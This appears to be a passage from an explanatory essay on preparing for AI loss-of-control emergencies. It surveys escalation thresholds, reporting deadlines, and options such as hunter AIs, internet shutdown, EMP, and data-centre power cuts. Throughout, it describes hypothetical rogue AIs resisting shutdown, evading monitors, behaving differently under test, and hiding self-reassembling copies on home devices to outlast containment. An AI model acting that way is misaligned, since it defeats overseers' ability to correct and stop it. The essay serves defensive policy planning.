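The players knew they had an emergency because it began with 26 deaths, but a real one might begin with something less obvious, like the message board at OpenAI. Another RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Companies' safety frameworks differ on how to escalate a risk, and experts do not agree on which abilities or warning signs matter most. Detection relies mainly on developers testing and monitoring their own models, which may behave differently in tests than in use. Once someone has downloaded and modified an open model, there may be nobody monitoring it.

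Somani and colleagues recommend a shared definition of loss of control, mandatory reporting, protection for whistleblowers and regular drills. They warn that containment may fail if an AI gains significant resources before anyone detects the risk.

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) offers one way to fill the gap. It sorts incidents with eight criteria, most of which concern how much harm has occurred and whether it is crossing borders. Three kinds of incident trigger an international response before anyone has confirmed harm: an AI helping someone towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a copy of a model leaving its developer's control, and the developer losing control of the model itself. Gomez and Machado explain in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that the developer who sees the first sign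 often cannot see the harm that follows elsewhere. If the rules required proof of harm, the report might come too late to intervene.

Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to alert governments by 19 July. The rule would not have helped in May, when the company had not yet recognised the problem. A threshold can shorten the response time, but it does much less to reduce the detection delay.

The legal deadlines for reporting are also long compared with some of the windows. California requires developers to report an imminent risk of death or serious injury within 24 hours. From January 2027, New York will allow 72 hours for safety incidents, and the European Union's code of practice allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. If a company recognised the illustrative swarm at the start but took the full five days to report it, the authorities would have about 34 hours before the swarm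 had grown a thousandfold.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares these deadlines and proposes setting thresholds much earlier. It first appeared in November 2025 as *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*. It recommends that Chinese regulators require developers to test regularly for dangerous abilities and commit beforehand to what they will do at each level, such as tightening security or delaying a release. This would fit into China's emergency law, which already divides emergency management into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. During the response, developers would suspend access to a dangerous model, and companies that rent out computing power would deny it the machines it needed to spread.

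A model can cross an ability threshold months before it does any harm, so this approach could give people much more time than waiting for an incident. But it relies on companies keeping their promises when they have the most to lose by doing so. Zhang and colleagues report that eight of the twenty companies that promised safety frameworks at a 2024 summit in Seoul had not published them. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. Zhang and colleagues therefore want the commitments written into law.

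### Sending another AI after it

Most of these safeguards come too late if an AI has already spread around the world. Michael Vermeer, a RAND scientist who co-wrote the report on the exercise, told Vox that people propose "wild options" for this situation without considering how well they would work. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three that the United States might be able to carry out alone, quickly and worldwide. It assumes that the AI is an imminent threat to humanity and self-sufficient, so people cannot stop it by refusing to work.

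One option is to release a second AI against the rogue one. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto the computers the rogue AI was using and waste its processing power. A "hunter/killer" would find and delete copies of the rogue AI.

Neither tool exists, and Vermeer doesn't estimate how long they would take to build. The work would probably have to be finished before the crisis. Once released, the tool could spread by itself, and a government could launch it from whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power. If both doubled their number of machines every 15.4 hours, a hunter that started on 64 times as many machines as the rogue AI did could make up for a head start of six doublings, or almost four days.

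Using a hunter AI would do the least damage to ordinary life if it worked, because hospitals and payment systems could stay on. But strict limits might make the hunter lose to a rogue AI that has none, and loosening them enough for it to win might let it escape human control too. The rogue AI might also find and use the hunter's off switch. Vermeer suspects that nobody could build a hunter that was both effective and reliably controlled, but he still thinks this approach is more likely to work than the other two.

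### Shutting down the internet

Cutting off the internet would make it harder for the AI to copy itself and coordinate its copies. Vermeer considers three ways to cut off the internet.

The United States has most influence over the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of this system. Nine of the organisations are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. If all the root servers stopped, most lookups would keep working for about a day, because many computers store copies of the records. The illustrative swarm would almost triple in that time. Even then, an AI might not be affected, because the names exist mainly for people's convenience and it could use the numerical addresses directly.

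A faster method would target the large network companies at the core of the internet. If they all withdrew the information that tells other networks how to reach them, almost the whole internet would become unreachable. The American government would need control of nearly all these companies at once, and most of them are probably based abroad. Automatic systems might reverse the change, and a capable AI might set up its own routes.

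People could also disconnect the equipment. The internet has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and over 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Disconnecting much more would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and satellites and private networks would still carry some data. Vermeer thinks nobody could physically disconnect the whole internet quickly enough to help.

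Even a partial shutdown would interrupt payments, factories, emergency services and military operations. It would also leave the AI running on every machine it had already reached. People would then have to find and delete it without the internet to coordinate, so the secure communications that RAND's players asked for would have to exist beforehand. An agreement with the network companies would save more time than any technical improvement, because most of the difficulty is in getting them all to act together.

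### An electromagnetic pulse

The most destructive option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the ground. Each explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse, which creates sudden high voltages in wires and circuits. The aim would be to destroy the electronics the AI runs on or the power grid that supplies them.

The weapons exist, and a missile can reach the other side of the world in under an hour. Covering a large area would take longer. By Vermeer's rough estimate, one detonation produces a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres, an area the size of Iceland. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take

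15,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 detonations.

The atmosphere would have to recover between them, and nobody knows how long that takes. The United States would also need enough suitable warheads and missiles, which Vermeer assumes it would have.

The electromagnetic pulse might do more harm to people than to the AI. A metal-clad building without windows weakens the pulse about tenfold, and large data centres may be well shielded. Power grids are more exposed because long cables pick up more energy. People could therefore lose their electricity and communications while the AI kept running on protected machines with their own power supply. Nobody can measure the effect beforehand without setting off a real pulse.

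Other nuclear powers would also see what looked exactly like the start of a nuclear attack, and might retaliate. The United States could try to explain, but it would be asking them to accept the destruction of their own infrastructure based on American evidence. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be viable.

He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to stop an AI that has spread worldwide. That conclusion depends partly on his choice of tools, which left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a group of data centres, and anything that would need long negotiations during the crisis. He expects local measures to work better when people know where the AI is, and thinks countries could do more together if they had planned for it.

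### Cutting the power to a data centre

Local measures also have problems. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, found that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut an AI's electricity quickly. Officials would first have to find the hardware, and if its owner refused to act, their most realistic option would be to go to court. Cutting the grid connection might not stop the machines either. In two recent events, backup power kept data centres running after they lost grid power. Colgan and colleagues complain that policy proposals focus on who should decide to stop an AI and neglect how anyone would do it.

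Frazier (2026) writes in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers want kill switches but have not made clear who would use them, what they would shut off or when that would be justified. The British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September, according to Hale (2026) in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. One objection, from the headline, is that a country's own switch would not protect it from superintelligences built in the United States.

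Some narrower switches exist or are technically possible. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a commercial product that stops a company's agents by blocking the credentials they need, and a 2024 proposal for chips that would stop working without a valid licence. The product would not stop an agent that had stolen other credentials, and the chips would need to be standard in every country with access to advanced hardware. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) notes that emergency shutdown systems are already common in refineries and chemical plants, but a rogue AI, unlike a refinery, could move or resist being shut down.

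### Containment and removal

Gruetzemacher's plan combines large and small measures. An AI operating worldwide would depend on five kinds of infrastructure: data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity. He orders these roughly by how much a shutdown would harm people, from least to most, and divides the response into three classes.

| Class | Against an AI that resists | Against an accidental loss of control |
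|---|---|---|
| 0: no serious restriction of infrastructure | Watch more closely and isolate individual systems, up to a single data centre | Automatic shutdown of a system, or a required human check |
| 1: serious restriction | Shut down computing clusters, cut networks and disable robots | Regulators order shutdowns and separate parts of the national network |
| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Shut down power and production | Several countries shut systems down together |

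If an AI resists, officials would move up the classes one at a time and keep each measure in place until they were sure it had worked. An accidental loss of control needs less caution, because the problem may stop once the systems no longer interact. Gruetzemacher also wants any automatic breaker to disconnect the system if the breaker fails.

Containment limits the damage, but copies of the AI may survive it. In one of Gruetzemacher's examples, an AI has hidden pieces of itself on many people's home devices, along with a small program that follows the news. When the program detects that governments are lifting the restrictions, it reassembles the AI, which now knows what went wrong the first time. Gruetzemacher therefore puts removal before restoration.

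A shutdown therefore keeps the threat from growing only for as long as society can endure the shutdown. If removing the AI takes three weeks but food and medicine run out after two, leaders will have to reconnect the networks before the AI is gone. Gruetzemacher thinks hunter/killer programs might be most useful during this pause, because they could search for hidden copies of an AI but cannot immediately cut off its power or network. Replacing the infected equipment would be more reliable, though he doubts anyone would do it unless the disaster had already come close to threatening humanity's survival.

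### How preparation moves the point of no return

Gruetzemacher hopes to turn some impossible recoveries into extremely costly ones. He proposes, among other things, that robots should need regular authorisation codes from a site under human control, with hardware that software cannot override. Suppose an AI seizes a million robots on a Monday and their codes expire on Friday. The robots would stop on Friday unless the AI had also captured the site that issues the codes. Stopping a million robots would be expensive, but people could still do it after Monday, when they might otherwise have passed the point of no return.

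The approach relies on limits that greater intelligence does not remove. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, argue that even a superintelligence would have to obey physics, information theory and the limits of computation. It could not close a purely manual switch over a network, for example. It might persuade someone to close the switch, but persuasion can fail or reveal the plan. Gruetzemacher wants to leave an AI with only such uncertain methods.

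Hardening would help much less against an AI that people wanted to keep. In *AI 2027*, a better switch would not have changed the minds of the officials who relied on Agent-5. But hardening would help with a problem that making AI obedient would not solve. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that defences able to stop a superintelligence would also work when a person was giving it orders, such as the head of a company trying to seize power.

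Preparation could also change when an AI attacks. Gruetzemacher expects strong defences to deter it, because it could be less sure of winning. But unfinished defences could prompt a concealed AI to attack sooner, as close monitoring could. Governments could reduce this risk by starting to build defences while AI systems are still too weak to win, and by protecting the most dangerous targets first.

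### The cost of a false alarm

A manual switch widens the window only if somebody is willing to use it, and the evidence for using it will often be poor. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks over ten trials. The monitoring never caught 20 of the attacks and caught only eight in all ten trials.

Gruetzemacher suggests that leaders should take a drastic measure once an incident has done roughly as much damage as the measure would do. This rule is sensible for a threat that stays the same size, but too slow for one that multiplies. If the damage starts at $100 million and doubles every 15.4 hours, it takes 6.4 days to reach the $100 billion that a shutdown might cost, and by then the threat has grown a thousandfold. Leaders need to compare the cost of the shutdown with the harm they expect, taking into account how likely that harm is.

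This example uses invented figures. A national shutdown costs $100 billion, and an AI that nobody stops does $10 trillion of damage. If leaders order the shutdown today, it has a 50% chance of stopping a real threat. They could instead investigate for three days and learn for certain whether the threat is real, but by then a shutdown would have only a 30% chance of working.

If the chance of a real threat is 10%, the expected cost of acting today is

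$100 billion + 10% × 50% × $10 trillion = $600 billion.

The expected cost of investigating first is

10% × ($100 billion + 70% × $10 trillion) = $710 billion.

Acting today is better than investigating first, even though there is a 90% chance that the alarm is false. If the chance of a real threat were only 2%, investigating first would be better, because it would cost $142 billion while acting today would cost $200 billion. The two choices cost the same when the chance of a real threat is just under 5%.

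| Change to the example | Act today if the chance of a real threat is above |
|---|---|
| None | 4.8% |
| Better reserves halve the cost of a shutdown | 2.4% |
| A faster investigation means a later shutdown still has a 45% chance of working | 16.7% |
| Waiting does not reduce the chance of success at all | Never: investigate first |

Reserves of food and medicine would therefore let leaders act on weaker evidence, as Gruetzemacher argues. The faster analysis that RAND's players asked for would instead let leaders learn more before they had to act, and so avoid many false alarms.

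The calculation makes early action look easier than it would be. A government that always acted at a 5% chance would order about 19 unnecessary shutdowns for every necessary one. After two or three unnecessary shutdowns, companies might stop obeying and voters might replace the leaders who gave the orders. A hostile AI or a foreign government could also fake warning signs to make a country shut down its own economy. Leaders would probably wait for much stronger evidence than the calculation requires, which would waste some of the time gained by preparation.

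Leaders who know they could still cut the power next week have less reason to cut it today, although by then the AI may be more deeply embedded and the shutdown more expensive. Triggering the response automatically would save time spent arguing, but Gruetzemacher considers automatic triggers generally unsuitable for the widest shutdowns because a false alarm would do so much harm.

Smaller steps avoid much of this problem. If isolating a few suspect data centres for a day cost $1 billion and the other figures stayed the same, acting today would be better whenever the chance of a real threat was above 0.05%. In practice, isolation would stop fewer threats than a national shutdown. But even if it raised the chance of success by only one percentage point over waiting, it would be worth ordering at a 1% chance of a real threat. The government would need to know which data centres to isolate and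 have the legal power to do it that day.
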